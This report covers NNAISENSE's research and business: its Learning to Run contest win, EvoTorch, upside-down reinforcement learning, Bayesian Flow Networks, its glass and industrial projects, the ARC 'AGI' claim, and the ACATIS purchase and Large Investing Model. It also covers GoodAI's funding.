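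### The Learning to Run contest

In 2017, NNAISENSE won a contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which teams had to make a simulated human body run as far as possible in ten seconds. Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Run challenge*, describe the body as a torso on two legs with nine muscles each. Soft balls fixed to the ground were obstacles, and in some runs a muscle that swings the leg forward was weaker than normal.

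Every hundredth of a second, the contestant's program received 41 numbers describing the body and the next obstacle. It returned 18 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each muscle. Like real muscles, these took time to build up force, so the program had to signal them before the force was needed.

The score was the distance covered minus a penalty for straining the ligaments:

score = *X*(*T*) − *λ* ∫ √*L*(*t*) d*t*

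*X*(*T*) is the position of the pelvis in metres at the end of the run, and *L*(*t*) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time *t*. Because of an early mistake, the organisers set *λ* to 10⁻⁷, lower than they had intended, so the score depended almost entirely on the distance. A run ended early if the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres, which counted as a fall.

NNAISENSE trained its controller in three stages and later released the code. In the first stage, staff watched several training runs and continued the most promising one. The example commands for the third stage use the ten obstacles of the final course and a learning rate one fifth as large as before. The whole process took at least a couple of weeks on a machine with 128 processors.

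The code has a setting that makes each muscle signal either fully on or fully off, rather than anywhere in between, which leaves 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible combinations at each step. The other settings match proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that several leading teams used. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, but limits how much the network can change in one update.

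The contest attracted 442 teams. The organisers' example program scored 20.1, five teams scored above 40, and the top score was 45.97. That fits Bloomberg Businessweek's report that NNAISENSE's runner averaged 4.6 metres per second and beat a Chinese team's runner, which averaged 4.2. Over ten seconds, that is a lead of about 4 metres. The prize was a computer worth $70,000. Koutník told the magazine, "It was important to show what we could do."

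NNAISENSE's runner was fast but not very steady. The company tested three versions of the controller on 4,000 runs each:

| Version | Average score, all runs | Average score, runs without a fall | Runs with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 43.53 | 46.01 | 8.75% |
| Plain | 43.23 | 46.06 | 9.98% |
| Robust | 41.52 | 43.92 | 8.20% |

The "robust" version gave up about two metres for a fall rate that was not clearly lower than the noisy version's.

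The final score was an average over ten simulations, so a few falls could have changed the result. The figures for the noisy version imply that a run with a fall scored about 18 on average, 28 less than a completed run. One fall in ten would have lowered NNAISENSE's score by about 2.8 metres and left it ahead, but two would have put it behind. If falls are independent, a controller that falls in 8.75% of runs has about a one in five chance of falling at least twice in ten. The organisers allowed each team three submissions in the final stage, which reduced this risk.

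The runners-up, from the Chinese company Megvii, focused on preventing falls. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Run with Actor-Critic Ensemble*, found that one bad step could leave the runner in a position it almost never recovered from. They trained ten networks to propose actions and ten more to rate them, and used the proposal with the highest average rating. In their tests, this reduced falls from 25 in 100 runs to 4 and raised the average score from 32.1 to 39.3. Their best run scored 42.0, well below NNAISENSE's average for a completed run. NNAISENSE therefore probably won because its runner was faster, though the two teams may not have tested on the same courses.

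The win is good evidence of engineering skill but weaker evidence about general AI, because the controller learned one skill in one body and people chose which training runs to continue. NNAISENSE warned that the result would be hard to reproduce, partly because the company had lost the original random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run.

Kidziński and colleagues compared the best controllers with recordings of people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated runners pushed off and lifted their legs at roughly the same times as the people, but bent their knees more on landing and moved their hips farther.

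### EvoTorch and evolutionary search

Contestants had to treat the running simulator as a black box. They could send it muscle signals and see how the body moved, but they could not calculate how a small change to one of the controller's weights would affect the distance. Ordinary neural network training depends on the gradient, which combines these effects for all the weights and shows which way to change each one.

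PPO gets around this by trying different actions and adjusting their probabilities. Evolutionary search instead creates a group of controllers with slightly different weights, scores each one, and bases the next group on the best. Suppose a controller has a single weight, now at 2.0. The search tries 1.5 and 2.5, and the runner covers 10 metres with the first and 14 with the second. The next group will centre on a value closer to 2.5. With thousands of weights, the search changes them all at random and combines the results of many trials.

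This kind of search suits control problems because it needs only a final score. It can work even if a muscle responds late, a collision changes the motion abruptly, or nobody has the equations of the machine. The trials are also independent, so many computers can run them at the same time. But a whole trial yields only one number, so a large network may need an enormous number of them. Developers usually need a fast simulator, because a real machine would be too slow or would break.

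In August 2022, NNAISENSE released EvoTorch, a free software library for this kind of search. It builds on PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, and can test many candidates at once on graphics chips or across several machines. Evolutionary search is decades old, so EvoTorch's main contribution was to make it faster and easier to use.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Upside-down reinforcement learning, from 2019, makes the reward an input to the network. The user specifies how much reward to collect and in how many steps, and the network outputs an action. Many other reinforcement-learning systems learn to predict how much reward each action will bring, and then choose the action with the highest prediction.

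The network can learn this by ordinary supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. The answers come from recordings of the agent's past actions. If the agent once collected a reward of 3 in three steps, the actions it took are an example of how to do that.

Suppose that an agent starts in room A and moves right, for no reward. In room B, it climbs a ladder and earns 2. In room C, it moves right again and earns 1. This invented episode gives six training examples:

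| Current room | Desired reward | Steps allowed | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Right |
| A | 2 | 2 | Right |
| A | 3 | 3 | Right |
| B | 2 | 1 | Climb |
| B | 3 | 2 | Climb |
| C | 1 | 1 | Right |

An episode of *n* steps can yield *n*(*n* + 1)/2 examples, so 100 steps can yield 5,050. Bad episodes are useful too. If the agent once moved left from room A and lost a point, the network has a correct example of how to earn −1 in one step. It can learn from this to associate moving left with a low reward and moving right with a higher one.

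To improve, the agent sets a target reward slightly higher than its best episodes earned, takes the actions the network outputs for that target, and adds the new episodes to the training data. This works only if the network can generalise from the rewards in that data to slightly higher ones.

*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports tests on tasks including two video games. In LunarLander, the agent receives eight numbers describing a spacecraft and chooses one of four actions to land it. It loses 100 points for crashing and earns 100 for landing safely, with smaller penalties along the way for being far from the ideal position. In TakeCover, the agent sees a room in which monsters shoot fireballs, and earns one point for each time step it survives, so a desired reward of 500 always goes with a horizon of 500 steps. The method was competitive with established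 algorithms and beat some of them, which is a strong result for a first version, although the problems were small.

Other researchers developed similar methods, the best known of which is Decision Transformer (2021). Like upside-down reinforcement learning, it predicts the next action from the current situation and a desired total reward. According to *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), such methods became popular for learning from fixed recordings because the alternatives can be hard to tune. They work particularly well when the recordings are close to expert level and the same action always has the same result.

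These methods can fail when results depend on luck. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1 or place a bet that wins 10 one time in 20 and otherwise loses 1. The bet loses 0.45 on average. But every recorded episode with a reward of 10 contains a bet, so a network asked for 10 will bet every time. Its training doesn't distinguish an action that came before a good result from one that reliably causes it. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling problem to show that the methods fail even with unlimited data. Asking for 1 would produce the safe choice, but users can't always know in advance which rewards are realistic.

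*Dichotomy of Control* cites counter-examples from 2020 and 2022 in which agents that collect their own data in random environments can also diverge in training, never settling on a stable solution.

One remedy is to group similar episodes and train on each group's average reward. All the bets would then count as −0.45, and a network asked for the highest average would take the safe reward. *Dichotomy of Control* objects that the grouping may still depend on chance. If the winning bets end up in their own group, the problem returns. A reliable method has to separate what the agent controls from what it doesn't, and the original upside-down method had no way to do this.

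### How Bayesian Flow Networks work

Four NNAISENSE researchers introduced a new type of generative model in *Bayesian Flow Networks* (Graves, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023). Generative models learn from examples to produce new data of the same kind, such as images or text.

The researchers explain their invention through two people, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to send Bob an image or a piece of text using as few bits as possible. She sends a series of noisy messages about it, and Bob tries to predict each one before it arrives. The better his prediction, the fewer bits it takes to send the message.

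Each round has five steps:

1. Bob has a simple estimate for every pixel or letter, which treats each one separately. Graves and colleagues call these estimates the input distribution.
2. He feeds them all into a neural network, which considers them together and returns a better prediction, the output distribution.
3. Alice adds random noise to the true data and sends the result. Her first messages are almost pure noise, and later ones are more accurate.
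4. Bob works out what messages he would expect if his network's prediction were right. The cost of the round is the mismatch between these and the messages Alice might actually send.
5. He uses the message he received to update his simple estimates, and the next round begins.

The update in step 5 follows Bayes' rule, which tells someone how far to change a belief in response to new evidence. For a pixel, Bob's estimate is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean *μ* and a precision *ρ*. Precision is 1 divided by the variance, so a higher value means less uncertainty. When a message *y* arrives with precision *α*, the new estimate is:

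*ρ*′ = *ρ* + *α*

*μ*′ = (*ρμ* + *αy*)/*ρ*′

If Bob starts with a mean of 0 and a precision of 1, and receives the message 0.8 with precision 3, his new precision is 1 + 3 = 4. His new mean is (1 × 0 + 3 × 0.8)/4 = 0.6. He moves three quarters of the way towards the message because it is three times as precise as his earlier estimate.

For a letter, Bob's estimate is a list of probabilities, and the message contains one number for each possible letter. Bob multiplies each probability by *e* raised to that letter's number, then rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. If he gives A, B and C a probability of ⅓ each and the message doubles only A's probability before rescaling, his new estimate is ½, ¼ and ¼.

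These updates are exact and need no learning, but they do not use context. A message about one letter does not change Bob's simple estimate of the next letter, even if both clearly belong to the same word. The network provides the context. In one example from the text experiments, it gave a high probability early on to a passage containing the date "one five six one", while the separate estimates for those letters were still uncertain.

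### How the network learns

Graves and colleagues train the network to make the total cost of the messages as low as possible. For a pixel with true value *x* and predicted value *x̂*, a message of precision *α* costs:

(*α*/2) × (*x* − *x̂*)²

Suppose the true value is 0.7, the network predicts 0.5 and the precision is 3. The loss is 1.5 × 0.2² = 0.06 nats, or about 0.09 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the network had predicted 0.6, the loss would have been 0.015 nats, a quarter as much.

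The full cost of sending an image is the sum over all pixels and messages, plus a final cost for sending the exact data once Bob's estimates are good enough. Alice can also divide the same information into more and more messages, each less precise. In the limit, the cost of the messages becomes:

*L* = average over times *t* from 0 to 1 of (*α*(*t*)/2) × ‖*x* − *x̂*(*t*)‖²

Here, *α*(*t*) is the rate at which Alice's messages add precision at time *t*, and ‖*x* − *x̂*(*t*)‖² is the squared error summed over all pixels. The average also covers the random noise in the messages. The formula for text has the same form but uses probabilities instead of pixel values.

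Precisions add up, so three messages of precision 1 have the same effect, on average and in their spread, as one message of precision 3. The training program therefore doesn't have to send Bob every message, which would be slow. It can choose a random time, generate the estimates Bob might have by then, run the network once, and change the weights to reduce the error.

To generate something new, the program draws a sample from the network's own prediction, adds noise and treats the result as Alice's message, since there is no true data for her to send. It updates the simple estimates, runs the network again and repeats. The vague estimates gradually become a definite image or text. More rounds give better results but take longer, and a user can choose the number of rounds after training.

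### The difference from diffusion models

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, also turn noise into data step by step. Their designers define a process that gradually adds noise to the data, then train a network to reverse it. The network receives a noisy version of the data itself.

In a Bayesian Flow Network, the network receives Bob's estimates. Generation starts from a fixed estimate, such as a mean of 0 for every pixel, instead of random noise. The network's inputs are therefore much less noisy, and the method does not require defining and reversing a noise-adding process. Graves and colleagues suggested that cleaner inputs might speed up learning on large datasets, but had not tested this.

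For images, the method differs little in practice from an existing one called variational diffusion. The training loss is very similar, and the experiments used almost the same network.

The difference matters more for text. A letter can't be slightly noisy, so a diffusion model that works directly on letters has to make sudden changes, replacing whole letters at random. A Bayesian Flow Network works with probabilities, which can change smoothly, for example from 34% to 36% confidence in a letter. This lets developers calculate how a small change in its input affects the output. Graves and colleagues hoped this would let them adapt techniques for steering and speeding up image diffusion. Other researchers had already made diffusion for text continuous, but their methods needed extra components that Bayesian Flow Networks don't.

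### Results on images and text

Graves and colleagues tested how well the model could compress data it had not seen in training. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and text from Wikipedia reduced to 26 letters and spaces (text8). Lower numbers are better:

| Data | Unit | Bayesian Flow Network | Closest comparison | Best result listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
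| MNIST | Nats per image | 77.87 | 77.58, the best without altered training images | 76.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Bits per colour value | 2.66 | 2.64, the best without altered training images | 2.49 |
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.41 | 1.45, the best earlier discrete diffusion model | 1.07 |

The methods that did best on images added altered copies, such as mirror images, to the training data. The best text model was trained on sequences twice as long.

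On photographs, the model reduced 8 bits per colour value to 2.66, about a third of the original size. Variational diffusion reached 2.65 after 10 million training updates. Graves and colleagues had time for only 5 million, and their model was still improving, so it might have matched that result with more training. They also trained a version with 16 levels per colour instead of 256. Its pictures looked better, presumably because the network no longer had to model fine differences that people hardly notice.

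These figures measure compression, and the researchers did not calculate a standard score for image quality. They showed that the new method could match diffusion on images, but not that it was better.

The text result is more interesting, because text was the main reason for the design. The model beat every discrete diffusion model that Graves and colleagues found. However, their network had more layers and trained on larger batches than the earlier diffusion models, which may explain some of the improvement from 1.45 to 1.41.

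An ordinary transformer that predicts one character at a time scored 1.23 bits per character on sequences of the same length. For 256 characters, that is about 315 bits, compared with 361 for the Bayesian Flow Network. The transformer has to run 256 times to write them, once for each character. The Bayesian Flow Network works on all the characters at once and scored 1.43 with only 100 rounds, but a much worse 1.70 with 10. It could trade accuracy for speed, but in 2023 it was not a replacement for the standard kind of language model.

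Later work has mostly applied Bayesian Flow Networks to different problems. By 2025, researchers outside NNAISENSE had adapted them to design molecules, proteins and crystals. A molecule combines continuous quantities, such as the positions of its atoms, with discrete ones, such as each atom's element. Bayesian Flow Networks can handle both with almost the same training procedure.

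## How did NNAISENSE go from general AI to factories and then to finance?

NNAISENSE sold other companies custom systems based on its research. By early 2017, its customers included the carmaker Audi and the German fund manager ACATIS, so it was working in finance long before ACATIS bought it. Most of the projects it advertised over the next few years were industrial, and startup.ch lists steel and glass production, robotics, 3D printing, autonomous vehicles and renewable energy.

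### A model car that parked itself

In December 2016, NNAISENSE and Audi showed a model car parking itself on stage at the NIPS conference. Startupticker printed a press release that outlines the method:

1. A recurrent network practised in a simulator, where it saw only raw camera images.
2. It learned by reinforcement learning to control the steering, accelerator and brakes.
3. The engineers transferred the trained network to the model car, which could then reach the parking spot from any starting position.

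A recurrent network was a natural choice for this task because a single image doesn't show how fast the car is moving, and the parking spot may drop out of view during a turn.

Moving a network from simulation to a real car is usually the hard part, because real light and tyres never quite match the simulated ones, and the network may have learned to exploit quirks of the simulator. The model car parked itself on a conference stage, which is reasonable evidence that its network had learned something about parking itself. But the press release gives no success rate, and there was no traffic or pedestrians on the stage.

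According to the press release, nobody had used reinforcement learning to park a vehicle before, and the car had learned "without a teacher", although people still had to build the simulator and decide what to reward.

### Quantenstein, the first investment program

ACATIS is a Frankfurt value investor, meaning it buys shares that look cheap compared with the underlying business. ACATIS says its partnership with NNAISENSE was more than ten years old in October 2025, which would mean it began within about a year of NNAISENSE's founding.

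NNAISENSE's first known product was Quantenstein, a program for choosing investments. *Swiss start-up and German fund manager to launch AI hedge fund* (Gravrand, 2017) reported that the program had been in development for almost two years and that a fund using it would launch soon. Jonathan Masci, a co-founder, told Gravrand that the result was "a portfolio manager which is completely automated".

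He described ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict an output from data about a company, such as its share price. For example, it might learn to predict a company's profit for the next year from several years of its accounts. The program could then rank companies by predicted profit relative to price, much as a value investor would.

### Why factories suit learned models

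Industrial process control means adjusting a running plant or machine so that its output stays within specification. Sensors in a modern plant continuously record temperatures, pressures and flows. These records are long sequences, and Schmidhuber and his colleagues had spent decades designing networks for that kind of data. Defects are expensive, so even a small improvement can pay for the software.

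The main difficulty is that glass spends a long time in the furnace, so a change in the settings affects its quality only much later. This delay also varies with how the furnace is running.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that glass takes 24 hours to pass through a furnace and that raising the temperature by 10 degrees would fix a defect. An operator raises it by 10 degrees and checks six hours later. The defect is still there, so he raises it by another 10, and he does this again after 12 and 18 hours. By the time the first change shows up in the finished glass, he has raised the temperature by 40 degrees, four times what was needed, and the next day's glass will be overheated.

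An experienced operator knows to wait for a change to take effect. This is slow when dozens of settings affect one another, each with its own delay, and guessing instead is risky. A model that predicts future quality from the current settings lets the operator see the likely result of a change before making it.

### From sensors to settings in a glass plant

NNAISENSE's best-documented industrial work is in glassmaking. One customer was SCHOTT, a German specialty glass maker that melts raw materials in large tanks at more than 1,600°C. Controls, Drives & Automation's *NNAISENSE demonstrates power of AI via new website* (2020) reports that neural networks evaluated data from sensors in the tanks and helped operators keep conditions optimal.

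Masci gave more detail in a talk on specialty glass, whose agenda BigMarker published. The agenda doesn't name the customer, though SCHOTT is the obvious candidate. It outlines a system with these parts:

1. A "digital twin", which is a model that imitates one particular plant. NNAISENSE built it from the plant's own data.
2. An analysis of which measurements matter most, to show engineers how the process works.
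3. Recommendations for the control settings.
4. An assistance system for the operators, which ran in the cloud and received continuous updates.

The people running the plant still made the decisions, and Masci spoke of "the road to full autonomy".

To control the furnace, a program has to turn a prediction into a setting. NNAISENSE's method for this is not public, but *Deep Learning-Based Control Optimization for Glass Bottle Forming* (2025) describes how another group did it, using a deep network and an "inversion procedure" on data from a real plant. The network predicts a result from the machine's settings. The inversion procedure starts from the desired result and looks for settings that would produce it. A simple way to do this is to try many settings in the model, which uses no glass, and keep those with the best predicted results.

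A model trained on plant records can also confuse cause and effect. If operators always raise the temperature when they see defects, then high temperatures and defects occur together in the data. The model may then recommend cooling the furnace to reduce defects, the opposite of what is needed. Engineers can prevent this by making small deliberate changes and recording what happens, but a plant manager may not want experiments on glass that has to be sold.

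The only figure for NNAISENSE's glass work is Masci's "10% increased quality", a marketing claim with no published comparison behind it. The term "quality" is not defined. In a plant where 90% of the pieces are good, the claim could mean 10% fewer defects, which would raise that share to 91%, or 10% more good pieces, which would raise it to 99%. It is also unclear from the agenda whether NNAISENSE measured the gain in production or calculated it with the digital twin.

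### Metal printing, turbine blades and a robotic hand

There is less evidence for the other projects. EOS, a German maker of industrial 3D printers, worked with NNAISENSE on metal laser sintering, in which a laser fuses powder layer by layer. The process has the same problem of delay as a glass furnace, because heat left from earlier layers affects later ones, and a flaw deep inside a part may not be found until the part is finished. Controls, Drives & Automation credits the resulting model with higher throughput, better quality and less waste, but gives no numbers.

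NNAISENSE worked with the Swiss drone company Sulzer & Schmid on inspecting wind turbines. Drones photograph the blades, and a network marks possible damage for experts to check first. This is much easier to sell than a controller, because an expert loses only a minute if the network marks a harmless stain, whereas a bad control decision can spoil a day's production. A missed crack is more serious, and the article doesn't give the rate at which the network missed them.

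startup.ch also lists a project with the automation company Festo, shown at the Hannover trade fair in 2019, on learning to control a soft robotic hand. All of these systems were built for one customer's problem. They used general methods, but none of them was a step towards general AI in the sense that a system which had learned to judge turbine blades would then find it easier to melt glass.

### ARC, the "world's first" AGI product

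In November 2022, NNAISENSE launched the Adaptive Rational Core (ARC), which it called the world's first solution for AGI. The claim appears in a summary of the company's press release by Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to businesses.

According to the summary, existing automation was too narrow. When a factory's supplies or orders change, engineers often have to stop the line and reconfigure it, and experts have to supervise the tuning of individual machines. ARC would learn step by step and could reconfigure and manage "entire industrial ecosystems" without costly downtime. Bas Steunebrink, the founder who directed NNAISENSE's AGI work, called it a move away from narrow AI towards "applied AGI and Industry 5.0".

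The agency mistakenly treats two different things as one when it describes ARC as based on "cognitive development robotics, otherwise known as Long Short-Term Memory". In developmental robotics, researchers try to make robots learn skills in stages, as children do. LSTM is a type of neural network, which such a robot might or might not use.

Steunebrink's earlier research suggests another possibility. In 2013, he and Schmidhuber were among thirteen researchers who presented AERA, a design for a controller that keeps improving itself after it leaves the laboratory. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson et al., 2013) says such controllers were ultimately meant to run machinery, including robots, power grids and plants. NNAISENSE described a similar purpose for ARC.

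### How AERA learns

AERA stores its knowledge as many small, readable rules, which Nivel and colleagues call models. Each rule links a cause to an effect. An invented factory example is "If valve 4 opens by one turn, the pressure rises by 2 bar within ten seconds."

The system can use this rule in both directions. If it detects that the valve has opened by two turns, it predicts a rise of 4 bar. If its goal is to raise the pressure by 6 bar, it works backwards and sets a smaller goal of opening the valve by three turns. Another rule may link that goal to a motor command. A plan is a chain of such steps, leading from the final goal back to something the machine can do right away.

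Each prediction also tests the rule that produced it. If the valve opens by two turns and the pressure rises by only 2 bar, the rule has failed. AERA uses reliable rules more often, eventually discards those that keep failing, and creates new ones to explain what it didn't expect. It starts from a "seed", a small amount of code written by people that includes its top-level goals.

A real plant produces far more data than AERA can process in time, so AERA estimates how much each piece of reasoning would help it reach its goals, does the most valuable first, and postpones or drops the rest. It also records its own successes, failures and delays as if they were sensor readings, so it can learn about its own performance the same way it learns about the plant.

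An LSTM, by contrast, would spread what it had learned about the valve over thousands of weights, together with everything else it had learned. If someone replaced the valve, engineers would normally have to retrain the network on new data, which might damage its other skills. AERA would only need to replace the rules that had stopped working, which would be an advantage in a factory that changes often.

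AERA is therefore a better match than LSTM for what NNAISENSE said about ARC, but this doesn't prove that ARC was built on AERA. The agency may also have been partly right. Nivel and colleagues allowed their system to use specialised programs, such as speech recognition or machine vision, for well-defined tasks, and an LSTM could do that kind of job inside a larger controller of another type.

The 2013 prototype learned to hold a conversation with people in real time by watching others do it. This was an ambitious test because nobody had programmed in the rules of conversation, but it is weak evidence that the system could run a plant. Nivel and colleagues also limited AERA to tasks that don't require strictly predictable behaviour, because a system that never stops learning may respond differently to the same situation later. Factory engineers usually want to know in advance what a controller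 will do. If ARC worked like AERA, NNAISENSE would have had to solve this problem before a cautious customer let ARC control expensive equipment.

### Did ARC deserve the name AGI?

ARC was meant for industrial operations. Even if it had done everything NNAISENSE promised, it could not have done most human work, so it would not have met the usual definition of general AI. "Applied AGI" is a vaguer phrase than "the world's first AGI" and easier to defend.

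Nivel and colleagues had set a stricter standard themselves. They wrote that future AGI systems, "to deserve the name", would have to learn complex tasks on their own, and pointed out that machines could not yet clean up a playroom as a five-year-old can. They described several levels of ability. At one of the lower levels, a system learns a single complex task, unknown to its designers in advance, in one situation. At higher levels, it learns several such tasks, then copes with new situations, and finally works in a wide range of environments.

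NNAISENSE could have shown where ARC stood on this ladder by installing it in a glass plant, then moving the same system to a warehouse and letting it learn the new job without reprogramming. Greater Zurich Area doesn't mention such a test or name any customer or factory that used ARC. The only support for the claim to have built the first AGI is therefore the company's own statement. ACATIS did not mention ARC when it bought NNAISENSE three years later.

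### ACATIS buys the company

ACATIS announced its complete purchase of NNAISENSE on 2 October 2025 but did not give a price. It wanted the Large Investing Model (LIM), a generative model of financial markets, and the purchase gave it exclusive access to the model and the right to develop it.

NNAISENSE kept its office in Lugano and its chief executive, Faustino Gomez. He said its fundamental research could now go directly into portfolio management. But the company would develop the LIM only for ACATIS. The announcement does not mention glass, metal printing or the other industrial work.

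ACATIS says the LIM is based on generative AI developed by NNAISENSE and Alex Graves, formerly of DeepMind. Graves was first author on the 2023 paper that introduced Bayesian Flow Networks, so the LIM almost certainly uses them, although ACATIS doesn't mention them by name. They would suit financial data, which, like molecular data, mix continuous quantities, such as prices, with discrete ones, such as a company's industry.

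### What the Large Investing Model predicts

The LIM generates possible futures for many investments at once. According to ACATIS (2026), it produces thousands of plausible market scenarios, and a second program, the optimiser, uses them to find the portfolio with the best return for its risk. At a conference in May 2026, Florian Trifterer of NNAISENSE argued that neither a single forecast, such as a 5% rise in a share price, nor a bell curve is enough for financial markets.

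The reason for predicting investments together is easiest to see with three imaginary shares and two equally likely scenarios:

| Scenario | Share A | Share B | Share C | Half A, half B | Half A, half C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20% | +20% | −10% | +20% | +5% |
| 2 | −10% | −10% | +20% | −10% | +5% |
| Average | +5% | +5% | +5% | +5% | +5% |

Shares A, B and C have the same average and range. But A and B rise and fall together, so owning both gives no protection, while A and C offset each other's losses. A model that forecast each share separately would not capture this, so the optimiser would have no basis for choosing C over B to pair with A.

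Bell curves make extreme events look much rarer than they are in real markets. Most shares fall together in a crash, but simple bell-curve models assume that shares are linked as loosely then as on a quiet day. A model that generates whole scenarios can include such crashes, provided it has learned how often they happen.

The optimiser makes accuracy more important because it searches for whatever looks best in the scenarios. If the model overrates a share, the optimiser will tend to buy a lot of it. Fund managers usually guard against this by limiting how much of the fund can go into any one share.

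### The planned fund and the one that came first

In its 2025 announcement, ACATIS said NNAISENSE planned to use the LIM in a market-neutral global equity fund "in the near future". A market-neutral fund buys shares it expects to do well and sells short an equal value of shares it expects to do badly, which means it borrows and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the fund has €100 in each group and the market falls, it makes €3 when the shares it bought lose 8% and the shares it sold short lose 11%. It makes the same €3 in a rising market if the first group gains 12% and the second gains 9%. The fund's return therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model can tell better shares from worse ones, so the fund would be an unusually clean test of the LIM.

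In March 2026, ACATIS's web page on artificial intelligence listed three AI funds and described none of them as market-neutral. The first known public use of the LIM was in a more conventional product, the ACATIS Altersvorsorgedepot UCITS ETF. Deutsche Börse (2026) announced that the ETF had begun trading in Frankfurt on 8 May. An ETF is a fund that trades on an exchange like a share, and "Altersvorsorgedepot" refers to an account for retirement savings.

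ACATIS first screens the market for 300 to 350 companies. The LIM and its optimiser then select about 50 of them and review the selection every quarter. Under the rules ACATIS (2026) set out at launch, each holding makes up between 0.5% and 5% of the fund. The mix of industries follows the MSCI World, a global share index that the fund tries to beat, and the managers decide the mix of countries themselves.

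These rules protect investors from the model's worst mistakes, but they also make its contribution hard to see. If the fund beats the index, it may be because people chose the 350 companies well. Because the fund only buys shares, it will fall when the market does, however good the scenarios are.

The fund is still small. Trackinsight put its assets at €15 million on 22 September 2026. Its annual costs are 0.4%, or about €60,000 at that size. ACATIS managed about €8.8 billion that April, according to Deutsche Börse's *About ACATIS*, so the ETF accounts for less than 0.2% of that amount.

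Seven months of trading can't show whether the model works. Suppose a fund has enough skill to beat its index by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and its lead typically varies by 5 points from year to year. It would take about 25 years of results for that average to be two standard errors above zero, the usual threshold for ruling out luck.

### Why markets are harder than factories

ACATIS (2026) reported that AI Global Equities, one of its older AI funds, lost 1.2% between 26 January and 27 April 2026, while the fund's index gained 2.6%. This isn't evidence against NNAISENSE's model, because the period is only three months and ACATIS doesn't say that the fund uses the LIM.

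The fund's manager, Kevin Endler, told investors that AI cannot yet learn superhuman skill in markets, as it has in the board game Go, because markets change, the information is always incomplete, and "we only have a history to work with".

This last problem was less severe in NNAISENSE's earlier projects. The company could train the parking network in a simulator for as long as necessary, and a glass plant makes the same product every day under the same laws of physics. Nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis with different settings. The LIM can generate thousands of scenarios, but it learned what counts as plausible from the one history that happened. If the next crisis is unlike any before it, generating more scenarios may not help.

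## Who paid for each company, and does that explain how its mission changed?

ACATIS was NNAISENSE's customer for about ten years before becoming its owner. GoodAI's main backer was its founder, Marek Rosa. This suggests that NNAISENSE had to adapt its mission to its customers and investors, while GoodAI could follow Rosa. The dates support that explanation for NNAISENSE's move into finance, but they fit the other mission changes less well.

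### How far $10 million goes

Rosa put $10 million into GoodAI around January 2014, after the success of Space Engineers. The game kept selling, and in April 2020 Rosa said it had sold more than four million copies. In 2016 he had told AI Business that GoodAI had "the luxury of being able to focus on basic research", with no pressure to turn out a product in the next year or two.

How much research the money bought depends on what a researcher in Prague cost. Suppose that the full cost, including pay, taxes, office space and computers, was between $50,000 and $100,000 a year. Suppose also that the team averaged 12 people in 2014, 20 in 2015, 25 in 2016 and 30 from 2017 onwards. The costs are guesses, and the team sizes are a rough fit to the numbers GoodAI gave at various times. A researcher-year is one person working for one year:

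| Cost per researcher per year | Researcher-years for $10 million | When the money would run out |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 200 | Autumn 2021 |
| $75,000 | 133 | Summer 2019 |
| $100,000 | 100 | Summer 2018 |

So Rosa probably had to add money, or GoodAI had to earn some, by 2021 at the latest. GoodAI's published company history mentions only the original $10 million. Some staff worked for paying customers, which would have made the money last longer, and the game's sales suggest Rosa could have afforded to put in more.

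### GoodAI's customers, EU projects and grants

By August 2016 GoodAI had a commercial division, GoodAI Applied. A GoodAI brochure describes 13 of the company's projects, including a chatbot for T-Mobile, a program to help people choose a diamond, and a model that predicted which of the energy company innogy's gas pipes were most likely to break. For the carmaker Škoda, the division spent two months building a system that classified sounds from cars, with a stated accuracy of over 95%. Martin Poliak, one of the brochure's two contacts for new customers, had also defended the tasks in the General AI Challenge, so people involved in the research spent at least some of their time on commercial work.

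GoodAI (2019) then announced GoodAI Solutions, a company it set up with the automation firm JHV-ENGINEERING. The new company took over some of the division's projects and managers, and sold quality control and early warnings of machine failure to factories. This was close to NNAISENSE's business. GoodAI said its own research on human-level AI would carry on as before. It gave no prices or revenue for any of this work, so there is no way to tell how much of the research customers paid for.

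GoodAI also received money from the European Union. Its *AI and game testing for European extended reality project (iv4XR)* (2021) describes a project with more than €3.5 million for eight partners to build AI agents that test games and simulations automatically. GoodAI used Space Engineers as its test case, so EU money helped develop a tool that Rosa's games studio could use. The project ran from October 2019 to December 2022, according to INESC-ID's *iv4XR*.

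The other project was VeriDream, on AI for robots. According to DLR's *International AI in robotics project VeriDream awarded 2 million euros* (2020), it had six partners and was due to run for two years from October 2020. GoodAI and the Italian consortium Synesis were to get small and medium-sized firms to use methods that other partners had developed. This mostly meant spreading existing research, though CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists continual learning, which GoodAI was also working on, among the problems VeriDream had to solve.

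If the partners in each project had shared the money equally, GoodAI would have received about €440,000 from iv4XR and €330,000 from VeriDream, though the real shares may have been quite different. Together, these estimates come to less than a tenth of Rosa's investment. Spread over more than three years, the money would have been useful but not enough to run a company of 30 people.

GoodAI also gave out grants. In *GoodAI announces $300,000 AI grant fund*, Rosa (2020) presented the fund as a way to speed up the company's work on AGI. He told prg.ai in *Marek Rosa* that GoodAI could not hire everyone it wanted to work with, because many researchers were committed to academic careers. GoodAI turned down proposals that strayed too far from its own research, which mostly concerned Badger.

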